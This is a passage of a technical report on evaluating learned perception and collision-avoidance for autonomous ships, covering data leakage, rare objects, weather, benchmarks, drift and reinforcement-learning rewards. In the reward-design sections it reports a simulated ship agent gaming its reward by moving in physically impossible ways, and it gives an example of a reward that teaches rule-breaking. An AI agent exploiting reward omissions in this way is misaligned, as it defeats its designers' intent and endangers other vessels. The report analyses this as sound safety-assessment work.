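When near-identical video frames end up in both the training and test sets, a model can score well on the test by remembering frames from its training. Researchers call this data leakage. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured how much it inflates scores for software that recognises types of ship from underwater sound. They trained some networks after dividing the recordings at random, and others after placing all of each ship's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

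| Collection | Accuracy, random division | Accuracy, no ship in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 68.5–71.0% | 58.3–58.8% |
| VTUAD | 82.1–88.8% | 34.5–41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 66.0–83.7% | 57.9–66.5% |

The VTUAD result is the most alarming. A buyer who saw the better figure would expect almost nine correct answers in ten, but would get about four in ten for ships the network had not heard before. The networks had learned to recognise individual ships and their surroundings more than types of ship.

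Hashemi and colleagues also found that doubling the number of different ships raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only 0.8 to 1.3. They recommend keeping all recordings of a ship in one set, doing the same with each day's background noise, and publishing the division of the data so that others can check it.

These figures are for sound, and the size of the effect may differ for cameras, but evidence from road vehicles points in the same direction. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) started with a clean division of car images and deliberately leaked some from one set into the other, in steps. Each of the first two steps raised the detector's average precision by more than 12%. Adding leakage to a division that already had some never raised it by more than 5%. An assessor can therefore test a division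 by deliberately leaking some images and retraining the detector. If the score hardly changes, the division may already contain leakage.

WUTDet shows why such a test is useful. Liang and colleagues filmed for three months from a 35-metre supply vessel near Zhoushan in China. They kept one frame every one to five seconds and removed images that looked too similar. They divided the rest 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, but do not report keeping each video within one set. Because a ship at anchor looks much the same five seconds later, the training and test sets may contain similar images of the same ship. The best detector's strict score of 0.718 therefore probably predicts its performance at other times in the same waters better than its performance in a different port.

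Liang and colleagues also compared detectors trained on different collections, using the merged test set of 3,276 images, and found that those trained on WUTDet performed better on unfamiliar data. But some of the test images came from WUTDet, which gave the detectors trained on it an advantage. Testing only on images from the other two collections would be fairer.

Dividing the data by recording removes the worst of the leakage, but the score still depends on which recordings end up in the test. Mohammadghavami listed every continuous recording from Split, with its weather and time of day, and never divided one between training and validation. One small detector still scored from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on which recordings he held back. It scored 0.87 on a separate test set, probably because those scenes were easier. All the footage came from one port, so these figures don't measure how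 well the detector would work at another. Ten of the 25 collections that Jungbauer and colleagues compared are also each limited to a single area, such as one lake or the surroundings of one city.

### Rare objects and the scores that hide them

A high overall score can hide complete failure on a rare type of object. Suppose a test set has 10,000 objects, of which 100 are kayaks. A detector that finds 99% of the other objects but no kayaks finds 9,801 objects, so its recall is 98%. ISO/IEC notes that any single measure reduces information and can obscure safety problems. Reporting recall separately for each type of object would reveal the failure on kayaks.

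Separate figures are less precise, however, because they rest on fewer examples. If a detector finds a share *r* of *n* kayaks, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval for its true recall, with *z* = 1.96:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If the detector finds 90 kayaks out of 100, the interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, so it might miss as few as one kayak in 17 or as many as one in six. The formula also assumes that the 100 sightings are independent. If all 100 labels come from four seconds of video of one kayak, they are closer to a single sighting, and the interval is far too narrow.

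SMD-Plus has this problem. According to Kim and colleagues, all 3,798 of its kayak labels come from two clips. The training clip, filmed in daylight, has 3,115 of them, and the test clip, filmed in darkness or twilight, has the other 683. Without special measures, the four detectors had an average precision of about 0.01 or less for kayaks.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples, but a more likely cause is that the networks had seen kayaks in only one scene and one kind of light. The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because sailing boats had only 1,360 training labels, fewer than half as many as kayaks, and the detectors scored 0.97 or more on them. The sailing-boat labels came from three clips, while the kayak labels came from one. The sailing-boat score is also not as good as it looks, because all 566 sailing-boat labels in the test set come from a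 single clip. In both cases, the number of labels overstates how much evidence there is.

Some objects are rare in training data because they are hard to film in sufficient numbers. The re-annotation researchers note that harbours have plenty of traffic, but only of particular kinds, and that buoys vary so much within and between regions that sampling them is expensive. A ship on a new route could therefore meet navigation marks unlike any in its training data. Drifting containers and logs are even harder to film because no crew can plan to meet one.

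Training data can contain few examples of distant ships, even of common types, yet a ship needs to detect boats at long range to have plenty of time to turn. Liang and colleagues found that objects covering less than 32 by 32 pixels make up only 0.16% of the labels in the public part of SeaShips, a widely used Chinese collection, and 0.46% in MVDD13, but 35% in WUTDet. Even so, the best detector on WUTDet had a strict score of only 0.57 for small objects, against 0.88 for large ones. More examples evidently do not solve the whole problem, because a distant boat also gives the network few pixels.

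### What synthetic images can add

Developers can also create examples, most simply by cutting a kayak out of one training picture and pasting it into others. Kim and colleagues chose objects to paste with a probability inversely proportional to the number of labels in their class, so kayaks were pasted more often than ships. In one version they pasted the objects once, before training, and in another they made new combinations on every pass through the data. The table gives the resulting average precision for kayaks.

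| Detector | No pasting | Pasted once | New combinations each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V4 | 0.010 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| YOLO-V5, small | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.162 |
| YOLO-V5, medium | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.259 |
| YOLO-V5, large | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.232 |

New combinations worked best, perhaps because they showed kayaks against many more backgrounds. But even 0.26 is far too low for a ship to rely on. Pasting also had unpredictable effects on other classes. With new combinations, the score for buoys rose from 0.69 to 0.86 in the small YOLO-V5 detector but fell from 0.88 to 0.71 in the medium one.

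Careless pasting can put a ship on land or make it an impossible size for its distance. In *SEALECT*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) developed a method that uses the layout of the scene, including the position of the horizon, to pick a suitable vessel. They checked whether each chosen vessel matched the real one in two angles of view, height in the picture and size. Random choice matched 1.4 of these four on average, the best general-purpose image matcher 2.0 and their method 2.4, so even their method often picks a vessel that does not quite fit. They tested only the choice of vessel, not whether a detector trained on the resulting pictures finds more boats.

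A simulator can generate whole scenes and label them exactly, because the program knows where every object is. The data set that accompanies *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), a simulator for groups of small uncrewed vessels, contains 14,385 scenes and 88,007 labelled vessels. To avoid leakage, its developers did not split any simulated sequence between training and test data. However, all the vessels are copies of 34 vessel models, which range from a five-metre boat to a 315-metre ship. If variety matters as much in images as Hashemi and colleagues found it does in sound, adding new vessel models would help more than adding scenes.

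Simulated pictures also differ from real ones in ways that a network can learn, such as cleaner water or sharper edges. Jungbauer and colleagues left purely synthetic datasets out of their comparison because generated images usually do not match real ones well enough. It is safest to add synthetic data to real training images and then use a test set of real images to check whether it helped.

### AIS records as training data for predictors

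Models that predict other vessels' movements often train on recorded AIS broadcasts. Nobody has to label these, because a ship's recorded position ten minutes later serves as the correct answer. An error in the record can therefore corrupt both the model's input and the position it is trained to predict.

The records also leave out many of the boats that are hardest to predict. International rules require AIS on large ships and passenger ships, but Mohammadghavami notes that many small vessels have no transponder. A predictor trained on AIS has therefore learned mostly from ships that turn slowly and follow regular routes, and it may predict that a motorboat will hold its course as steadily as a tanker.

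Crews enter some AIS fields by hand, including the type of ship and whether it is at anchor, and they can forget to update them. Hashemi and colleagues took ship types from AIS and kept only the recordings with each vessel's most frequent label. Some vessels must therefore have had more than one type on record.

Gaps in reception cause a subtler error, because developers often fill them with straight lines. For example, a ship out of the receiver's range might steam north at 12 knots for three minutes, then turn sharply and steam east for three more. It would travel 1.2 nautical miles, but the known positions before and after the gap would be only 0.85 nautical miles apart. The repaired track would show the ship moving diagonally at 8.5 knots and, at the moment of the turn, would place it almost 800 metres from its true position. A network trained on many such repairs would learn that ships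 slow down and cut corners. It might then predict that a turning ship will pass clear when the ship is heading for a collision.

Discarding every track with a gap avoids these false turns but biases the data, because small boats with weak transmitters are likely to have the most gaps. The frequency of gaps depends on the receivers, the traffic and the equipment on board, so a figure from one coast is a poor guide to another. Assessors can measure how common gaps are in the training data by counting intervals longer than a minute and jumps that imply an impossible speed. They can then delete stretches from complete tracks, fill them in using the developer's method and compare the result with what the ships did.

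### Auditing a data set against the hazards

An audit should start with the labels, because every later check relies on them. A second person can review a random sample of labels to find wrong classes and loose boxes, but this will not reveal objects that nobody marked. To find those, someone has to label a sample of whole pictures without seeing the existing boxes.

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 then gives four criteria for judging whether the data suits the task. They start from the hazard analysis, which lists the dangerous situations the designers have identified. Suppose one hazard is a collision course with an undetected kayak, and a developer offers SMD-Plus as evidence.

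1. **Does the data include every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis?** SMD-Plus contains kayaks, so it passes for this hazard. It has no people in the water as a class, and would fail if the analysis listed them.
2. **Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situation?** They do not, because every kayak in the test set is in the dark or at twilight. Nothing shows how the detector would perform in daylight or fog.
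3. **Are the test data large and diverse enough?** The 683 labels look sufficient, but they come from one clip and may show only a few kayaks.
4. **Do the results stay stable when the input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant?** The assessor can brighten, crop or mirror the pictures and see whether the detector still finds the kayaks.

For the second criterion, ISO/IEC suggests combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software testing. For example, four types of boat, four kinds of light, three sea states and three distances make 144 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of conditions, such as a wooden boat and mist, but they may not reveal a failure that needs three conditions at once.

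ISO/IEC ties the amount of test data to the risk reduction that the hazard analysis requires. If a ship must detect at least 99% of kayaks, its detector would have to find the kayak in 299 out of 299 independent sightings to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Few datasets have close to that many independent sightings of any rare object.

For the fourth problem, ISO/IEC recommends keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by having a different team or organisation do the testing. An outside team could record its own footage of kayaks in a port the developer has never visited, which would also rule out leakage between the training and test data.

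When an audit finds a gap in the training data, developers can collect more pictures, generate some in a simulator or remove some of the common examples to balance the data. If they still can't get enough pictures of kayaks at twilight, for example, they can limit the detector's operational design domain to daylight.

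## How do weather, light and traffic degrade learned perception?

Restricting a detector to daylight avoids the problem of darkness, but low sun, fog, spray and busy harbours can still remove information from the image before the detector receives it. Better training data can help a network recognise a faint kayak, but not one that doesn't appear in the image at all.

### What the sea does to a camera picture

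A camera pixel can record only a limited range of brightness. When the sun is low, its reflection drives pixels to their maximum, so a white hull and the water around it appear equally white. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the shaded side of a boat appears black. In *MULTIAQUA*, a collection of recordings from Slovenian waters, Muhovič and Perš (2025) describe how glitter and high contrast can hide important parts of a scene in its brightest or darkest areas.

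Calm water reflects boats, piers and trees, and a detector may report the reflection as an obstacle. In rougher water, low boats disappear in the troughs between waves for seconds at a time, while breaking waves and wakes leave white patches about the size of a distant hull.

Fog mixes the light from an object with light scattered by the air in between. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for the recorded brightness *g* of a point whose true brightness is *f*:

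*g* = *f t* + *A*(1 − *t*).

Here *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through, which shrinks exponentially with distance. Suppose a dark hull has a brightness of 0.2, the fog has a brightness of 0.8, and visibility is two nautical miles, so 5% of the light gets through at that distance. Close up, the hull differs from its background by 0.6. At one mile the difference is 0.13, and at two miles it is 0.03, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture. Developers can make foggy training pictures by applying the same formula to clear photographs, if they can estimate the distance to each point.

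Falling rain mostly adds fine streaks, but a drop on the lens blurs part of the image until it runs off or a wiper removes it. At night, random sensor noise can exceed the contrast between a hull and the water, and shore lights and their reflections may resemble navigation lights.

Even in perfect weather, a detector can miss a boat simply because it is far away. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 3,840 pixels wide, a five-metre boat two nautical miles away is four or five pixels long. Many detectors shrink the image before processing it. At a third of the original width, the boat is one or two pixels long.

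In a crowded harbour, boats hide one another, and their masts and hulls are hard to distinguish from the buildings behind them. A detector may then report two boats as one. The error matters little while both are moored, but the tracking software may fail to notice when one of them pulls out.

Developers can test some of these effects by distorting existing pictures. According to *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025), Wang and Leuven applied 15 distortions in 2024, including noise, blur, fog and contrast changes, and concluded that real-time detectors were not robust to them. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but adding artificial fog to a sunny photograph leaves out much of what real fog changes, such as traffic and the lights ships switch on.

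### LaRS, a benchmark sorted by condition

*LaRS* (Lakes, Rivers and Seas), by Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023), was the most informative early test on real pictures. It contains 4,006 pictures taken from boats around the world, with a label for every pixel. Each picture also has tags from a list of 19 scene attributes, such as night, strong reflections or a dirty lens. The researchers kept all pictures from the same video in the same set, which avoids the worst data leakage between sets.

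The study tested 27 networks. Nineteen sorted pixels into water, sky and obstacles, and the other eight also separated and classified individual obstacles. For the first group, a moving obstacle counted as found if the network marked more than 70% of its pixels as obstacle. The best network in that group, KNet, found 80% of these obstacles, but about a third of its detections were false (68% precision). It processed about four images per second. Two much faster networks found only 64–65% of the obstacles.

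Performance dropped substantially at night and in strong reflections, but dusk and moderate reflections did little harm. Rivers were harder than lakes and open sea, perhaps because they have more reflections and more varied backgrounds. Among the other conditions, performance was worst with rain, dirty lenses and floating plants or debris, and best with sun glitter, fog and wakes.

The good result in fog covers only boats that annotators could make out, with some help from neighbouring frames. If fog hid a boat completely, the boat had no label, and the test did not count a network's failure to find it. The result therefore does not show that cameras work well in fog. The pictures of sun glitter may have the same bias. Measuring how often a detector misses boats in fog requires an independent record of where the boats were, for example from satellite positioning receivers on the boats.

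The overall scores probably understate everyday performance, because Žust and colleagues looked for difficult scenes and included images on which an earlier network had failed. Comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute scores.

LaRS also showed that training in one kind of water transfers poorly to others. The table gives KNet's results on the LaRS test images after training on different datasets.

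| Training pictures | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325, sea only | 70% | 28% | 40% |
| ROSEBUD, rivers only | 57% | 30% | 40% |
| MaSTr1478 (mostly sea) and ROSEBUD together | 68% | 55% | 61% |
| LaRS | 80% | 68% | 73% |

When trained only on pictures of the sea, the network still found 70% of the obstacles, but almost three in four of its detections were false. A ship with such a detector would repeatedly slow down for reflections. LaRS also has the most training pictures of these collections, which may explain part of the gap.

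### Results from 2026

The Maritime Computer Vision workshop (MaCVi) runs regular competitions on shared data, including LaRS. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) report the results from April in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. One competition scored networks from 0 to 100 on how well they outlined, separated and classified everything in a picture. The best network in 2023 scored 42. The best entry in 2026 scored 54, and PanSR, a specialised maritime network that the organisers ran for comparison, scored 57.

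PanSR's total combines a score of 95 for water, sky and fixed obstacles such as piers with a score of 43 for moving obstacles. Missed boats explain only part of the lower score, which also falls when the network classifies a rowing boat as a paddle board. But the detection rate, which ignores class, was lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous.

Weather changed the ranking. The two best entries beat PanSR at night and in heavy reflections, and the winner also beat it in rain, fog and overexposed pictures. Both started from networks already trained on huge general image collections, which Kiefer and colleagues credit for their robustness. PanSR was better at finding small obstacles. A single overall score would therefore be a poor guide for choosing between them, since a harbour ferry that sails at night has different requirements from a cargo ship that needs early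 warning.

Another competition required entrants to process at least 30 frames per second on a small onboard computer. The winner found 70% of moving obstacles with a precision of 63%. Its F1 score was 66%, slightly below the previous year's winning score of 67%, so the best result for small boats with little computing power had not improved in a year.

Large ships can carry more powerful computers, but even these have limits. In a competition for thermal cameras, 63% of the labelled objects covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, and a typical buoy or other navigational object measured about 8 by 19. The winning team combined six networks and reached an average precision of 0.83 by the usual measure and 0.49 by the strict one. Its system needed two to three minutes per picture on a data-centre processor, and a ship at 12 knots travels about 740 metres in two minutes. The third-placed team scored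 0.47 on the strict measure while processing 1.5 pictures per second, which makes its system far more practical for a ship. The winner had also trained on the unlabelled test pictures, using its own predictions as labels, so it may score lower on new pictures.

Liang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 20 detectors on their pictures from Zhoushan. Transformers, networks that relate distant parts of a picture to one another, were the most accurate on small ships, but convolutional networks were faster.

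*5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) describes the November edition, which had no competition for obstacles on the surface. One of its tasks, working out a boat's path from video taken on board, shows how little visual information a camera gets from open water. A standard program produced errors averaging 58% of the distance travelled, while assuming a straight line at constant speed gave 28%. The three best teams reduced the error to between 9% and 11%, partly by measuring how the water surface moved past the boat. That measurement carried little information in the only thermal test clip, so all three assumed constant speed for it.

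### What other sensors add, and where they fail

Because bad light and weather strongly affect cameras, most designs add sensors that work on other principles. The table summarises the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

| Sensor | What it adds to an ordinary camera | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Heat differences, visible in darkness | Warm backgrounds, heavy rain, coarse pictures |
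| S-band radar | Long-range detection in bad weather | Wave echoes, rain, other radars, low resolution |
| X-band radar | Finer detail on small targets | Wave echoes, rain and snow, other radars |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Height and approach speed | Heavy rain, other radars, short range |
| Lidar | Exact distance and shape | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections from water |
| AIS | Identity and reported movement | Transmitters switched off, false signals, radio interference |

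Fog hardly weakens X-band radar signals, because its droplets are far smaller than the radar's three-centimetre waves. Liu and colleagues' claim that X-band radar fails in poor visibility is therefore too broad, and their own comparison lists only rain and snow as weather problems for it.

Heavy rain degrades almost every sensor in the table, so adding sensors protects much less against a downpour than against darkness. Detection also depends on the target. A small wooden boat reflects little radar energy, may carry no AIS transmitter, and may show little contrast on a thermal camera if it has drifted long enough to cool to the temperature of the water.

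Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, also requires software to match radar detections to boats in the camera image. In the image from the camera described earlier, one degree of radar bearing covers about 58 pixels, more than ten times the length of the five-metre boat two miles away. That strip may contain only one boat in open water but several in a harbour, where the software can attach the radar's distance to the wrong one. Pitching and long-term vibration make the alignment between the sensors worse.

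Muhovič and Perš showed that a network with several sensors may hardly use some of them. They trained networks on daytime recordings, tested them at night on the Ljubljanica river, and scored them by the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, where 100 is perfect.

| Sensors and training | All classes, day | All classes, night | Moving obstacles, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 94.3 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
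| Camera, thermal and lidar, ordinary training | 88.8 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| Same sensors, every example repeated with a blank camera picture | 93.0 | 72.2 | 32.7 |
| As above, with extra training outputs for each group of sensors | 93.6 | 74.3 | 37.3 |

With ordinary training, adding thermal and lidar sensors to the camera did not improve the network's score for moving obstacles at night. The camera had been enough to get the right answer in daylight, so training did little to make the network use the other sensors. When Muhovič and Perš removed the camera image at night, the network's score for moving obstacles fell to zero, even though it still had thermal and lidar data. Repeating each training example with a blank camera image forced the network to learn from the other sensors. The best version then did slightly better at night without the camera than with it.

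Muhovič and Perš took the daytime test pictures from the same recordings as the training pictures, which probably inflates the daytime scores. The night test has only 200 pictures, all from one session. Because the colour pictures were too dark, annotators labelled the thermal ones, which may favour networks that use thermal data. The difference between the training methods is too large for these limitations to explain, but the size of the drop from day to night could be quite different elsewhere.

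The April MaCVi competition used the same collection. According to Kiefer and colleagues, the winner's overlap for moving obstacles fell from 79 by day to 35 at night, and the second-placed team's fell from 70 to 7. A buyer who compared only the daytime scores would think the two systems were similar. An assessor should therefore ask for results with each sensor switched off in turn, as well as with all of them working.

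### Why repeated looks may not help

A camera takes many pictures of an approaching boat, so missing it in one picture need not matter. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and examines ten pictures. If errors were independent, the probability of missing the boat every time would be

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or once in ten billion encounters. Now suppose that glare hides the boat throughout 1% of encounters. The detector then misses it in all ten pictures at least 1% of the time, which is a hundred million times as often.

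These two detectors have the same overall recall, 90%, if the second one misses 9.1% of boats in pictures without glare. To tell them apart, testers have to count how many whole encounters pass without a timely detection.

Errors are especially likely to persist when two vessels are on a collision course, because each stays on the same bearing from the other if both hold their course and speed. The motorboat in the earlier example, which starts two miles ahead of the cargo ship and one mile to its right, stays 27 degrees off the bow for the whole ten minutes. If the sun is low in that direction, the boat remains in the glare for nearly the whole approach. A drop of water or patch of salt on the lens can hide it for just as long, whereas a boat that will pass safely moves across the picture and out from behind the obstruction.

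The same reasoning applies to sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of boats. With independent errors, both would miss the same boat in 1% of encounters. But if heavy rain defeats both in 2% of encounters, and their remaining errors are independent, the combined figure is

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)² ≈ 0.027,

or almost three times as high. Adding a second network that uses the same camera helps even less, because both networks receive the same wet or overexposed picture.

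### New conditions and slow change

Some conditions are missing from the training data from the start. If a harbour ferry's developers filmed only between May and September, its detector may fail in the first snowfall, even though neither the detector nor the harbour has changed since approval. Testing in snow could have found the gap.

Data drift develops after deployment. For example, salt and cleaning slowly scratch the glass in front of a camera, and its pictures lose contrast. Suppose a detector initially gives a certain type of boat a score of 0.65, and the ship reports anything that scores at least 0.5. If the scratches lower the score by 0.01 a month, the ship will report that boat for fifteen months and miss it in the sixteenth. A crew that notices only whether the boat appears on the screen will get no warning that the score is falling.

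For an example of concept drift, suppose a model has learned from AIS records that ferries leaving a certain berth soon turn north. The ferry company then opens a new route to the east. Ferries on that route leave the berth in the same way, so their early tracks match the records, but the model wrongly predicts that they will turn north.

Data drift and concept drift need different checks. Software can detect much data drift without the correct answers by comparing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of this month's images with those of the training images. Detecting concept drift requires comparing the model's outputs with what happened. This is easy for a route predictor, because the ferry's actual position arrives by AIS a few minutes later. For a camera detector, the operator could track the monthly share of vessels confirmed by radar or AIS that the camera also detected, at a fixed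 range and in similar visibility. This check would not cover boats that neither radar nor AIS detects.

Retraining on recent data can correct drift, but it raises the question of approval again and can introduce a new bias. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of TR 5469, warns that reinforcing a model with more and more examples of common cases steers it away from rare but real ones. A shipowner who retrains a detector on a year of mostly calm voyages may make it worse in storms.

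### Detecting that the system is out of its depth

Murray and colleagues argue that the perception system must always estimate how accurate its detections, positions and classifications are, so that the navigation system can decide whether to rely on them. When no instrument can show that conditions have changed, the system has to detect the change from the data.

**Out-of-distribution detection** measures how far an input lies from the training data. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, applied it to a vessel's movements:

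1. One network takes the last 60 seconds of the vessel's motion and control settings and predicts the next 60.
2. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the predicted motion into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has trained only on normal operation, it reconstructs normal motion well and abnormal motion badly.
3. If the reconstruction error is large, the system reports that the vessel is heading for an abnormal state.

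Isaku and colleagues tested an anomaly detector on five simulated vessels with sensor noise, rudder faults and sudden currents. On several of them, it gave an abnormal moment a higher alarm score than a normal one up to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for steering faults and unusual currents, but it is little evidence that the method would work with cameras. Developers of self-driving cars have used autoencoders on camera images, and the method should detect fog, which changes the whole image. But an unfamiliar boat measuring 20 by 10 pixels fills only about one ten-thousandth of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, so it hardly changes the autoencoder's total error.

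A high ranking score also doesn't determine how many false alarms the operators will get. If the system checks once a minute and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of normal minutes, each ship produces about 14 false alarms a day. Murray and colleagues want to minimise calls to the remote centre, but raising the alarm threshold makes the system miss more abnormal cases.

**Calibrated uncertainty** means a detector's scores match how often it is right. About 80% of detections that score 0.8 should be real. Developers can check this on test images and adjust the scores, but the adjustment holds only for similar conditions. A detector that is well calibrated on overcast days may give sun glitter a score of 0.8 and be wrong most of the time. Calibrating the scores of reported detections also doesn't help find boats that the detector missed.

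LaRS offers some evidence on the value and limits of such estimates. Some of the networks could mark an area as "void" when no class was likely enough, and void made up about 24% of the best one's predictions on moving obstacles. When Žust and colleagues counted void areas as obstacles, along with everything the network had recognised, it reached an F1 of 71%, close to KNet's 73%. Treating uncertain areas as obstacles is therefore a workable precaution. But the network was also confident enough to label many buoys, swimmers and animals as water rather than void.

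Confident errors, particularly about unfamiliar objects, are the main weakness of any method that relies on the network's own confidence estimate. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) gives fires and flags that warn of divers as examples of hazards outside the usual training data. It proposes a fallback in which a general model trained on images and text interprets the scene and picks from a list of permitted manoeuvres. The model's wider knowledge could help it recognise a diver's flag, but the prototype uses only a camera, so glare or a dirty lens would affect the fallback too.

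**Sensor disagreement** can reveal many errors that the network makes with high confidence. If radar tracks a steady echo where the camera system detects only water, the ship can slow down or alert an operator without first determining which sensor is right. Radar echoes from waves can cause false alarms. The comparison gives no warning when both sensors miss the same boat, so its value depends on how often they fail together.

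A ship can identify some camera blind spots without machine learning. Its position and the time give the sun's direction, and a wash-and-wipe cycle can show whether a blurred patch is on the lens. The navigation system can then treat the affected part of the camera's view as unobserved, even if the detector classifies it as open water with high confidence.

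## When is a learned collision-avoidance model immature?

Even if a ship detects every boat around it, its learned planner may have little record of choosing manoeuvres well. Clause 8.7 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety, describes maturity as how developed and error-free a technology is in a particular application. A new method has risks that are unknown or hard to assess, because engineers have little experience of it.

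Maturity depends on the application, so a method that is mature in one place can be immature a few miles away. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that replays ship traffic recorded in the Singapore Strait in 2024 and lets a learned model steer some of the ships. One method they tested was reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a model that imitates human navigators. It reached 99.6% of its destinations at two busy crossings, but 42% in the strait's western traffic lanes, where it was trained separately.

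For years researchers gathered little experience with collision-avoidance algorithms. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020 on navigation and collision avoidance, most of which used optimisation rather than learning. In 86 of the papers, researchers tested their algorithm on one to twelve simulated scenarios. Three papers used a real or model boat, and the other 43 described no test. Researchers tried to comply with the COLREGs in only 48% of the papers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use thousands of encounters, but still mostly in simulators.

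### How an agent learns to give way

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained agents for the open sea with one other motor vessel present. The agent's ship had to give way in crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. Each step of training covers 15 seconds of sailing:

1. **State.** The agent receives eleven numbers. They describe its own speed and rate of turn, the other ship's distance, direction, speed and relative heading, and the distance and direction of the goal.
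2. **Action.** It chooses how hard to accelerate or brake and how quickly to change its rate of turn.
3. **Simulation.** The simulator moves both ships forward by 15 seconds.
4. **Reward.** The agent gains points for getting closer to the goal and for arriving. It loses points for violent control inputs, for heading away from the goal outside encounters, for unusual speeds and for breaking a give-way rule. It also loses points if the safety circles around the two ships, each 900 metres in radius, overlap.
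5. **Update.** After many such steps, the training algorithm makes actions that earned more than expected more likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour.

Each agent trained for 20 million steps, or about nine and a half years of simulated sailing, an amount of practice that only a simulator can provide.

### Rewards that favour bad behaviour

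An agent maximises its total reward, so a badly balanced reward can teach it to break the rules. In an invented example, giving way in a crossing loses the agent 12 points of progress, while holding course breaks the rule and loses it 10. The agent scores two points higher by holding course, so training will make it do so more often. The software has no fault in the ordinary sense, and the reward keeps rising during training.

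Adding a large penalty for collisions may not correct this. If the other ship nearly always swerves, holding course might cause a collision in only 1% of encounters. A collision penalty of 100 points then adds one point to the average penalty for breaking the rule, bringing it to 11, which is still less than 12.

Delay weakens a penalty further. In the set-up used by Müller and colleagues, the program takes 210 seconds, or 14 steps, to establish whether the agent has obeyed the rule. Each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward or penalty by 1%, so a penalty of 13 points would count as 13 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 11.3, when the agent chooses its action. If the loss of 12 points from obeying the rule came at once, the agent would still score better by breaking it. A very large penalty can instead make the agent keep so far away from traffic that it never arrives.

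In some encounters, Müller and colleagues' agents risked a collision by continuing towards the goal without attempting a manoeuvre, even though the reward penalised this.

In the Singapore simulator, a PPO agent with no penalty for straying from human behaviour scored well on arrivals and collisions but moved strangely. Steering one ship among recorded traffic in the western traffic lanes, it reached 99.7% of its destinations and collided in 4.9% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for the model that imitated human navigators. It strayed from the recorded tracks by almost 900 metres on average, compared with 73 for the imitator. In a typical episode, it also accelerated at up to three knots per second and at some point moved almost directly backwards relative to its bow.

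The simulator let the agent set its position and heading independently, within loose limits, which no large ship can do. The reward covered progress, clearance, arrival, collisions and leaving the area, but not staying in the lane or moving like a ship. The agent exploited these omissions, which is known as reward hacking. This behavior showed up only in the extra measurements of track and motion.

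Assessors can find some weaknesses of this kind by reading the reward function before training. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) deduct 50 points for a collision, 25 for running out of time and 5 for leaving the permitted area. An agent about to run out of time could therefore lose fewer points by leaving the area, unless other parts of the reward outweigh the difference. An assessor could check whether the trained agent does this.

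### Why the COLREGs are hard to learn

A program can penalise a violation only if it can detect one. The COLREGs require a give-way vessel to alter course enough for the other ship to notice, but they specify no angle, so Müller and colleagues had to choose their own thresholds. Under these thresholds, an encounter counts once it has lasted 60 seconds. The give-way vessel must then turn by at least 20 degrees within 75 seconds and remove the risk of collision within 150 seconds.

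Training penalises an agent for turning 19 degrees but not for turning 21, although an officer on the other ship would hardly notice the difference. Because turning slows the ship's progress, training also favours the smallest turn that avoids the penalty. A careful officer might turn further in haze, or when the other ship seems slow to react.

The requirement of "good seamanship" is even harder to quantify. Porres and colleagues regard this as an argument for machine learning, which tends to do well where nobody can write a full specification. The argument has some force, but an agent still needs either a reward, which is itself a kind of specification, or examples of good seamanship to copy. Critical encounters are rare in recorded traffic, as Müller and colleagues and Krasowski and Althoff point out, so a model that copies recorded voyages has the fewest examples of the situations where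 it needs them most.

The rules' focus on pairs of ships can also create conflicts. A ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also give way if a third vessel is crossing from starboard. An agent trained on pairwise rules incurs a penalty whatever it does, so the relative size of the penalties determines which duty it neglects. Müller and colleagues avoided such cases by using only two ships. They conclude that researchers first need formal rules that several ships can obey at the same time.

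### Two-ship encounters on the open sea

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce reliable behaviour even with two ships and clear rules. Müller and colleagues compared it with a method that searches for an agent's weaknesses during training. In each round, an optimiser tries up to 320 behaviours of the other ship for each of 16 starting positions, looking for cases where the agent breaks a rule although the other ship obeys the rules. The agent then trains on the cases the optimiser finds.

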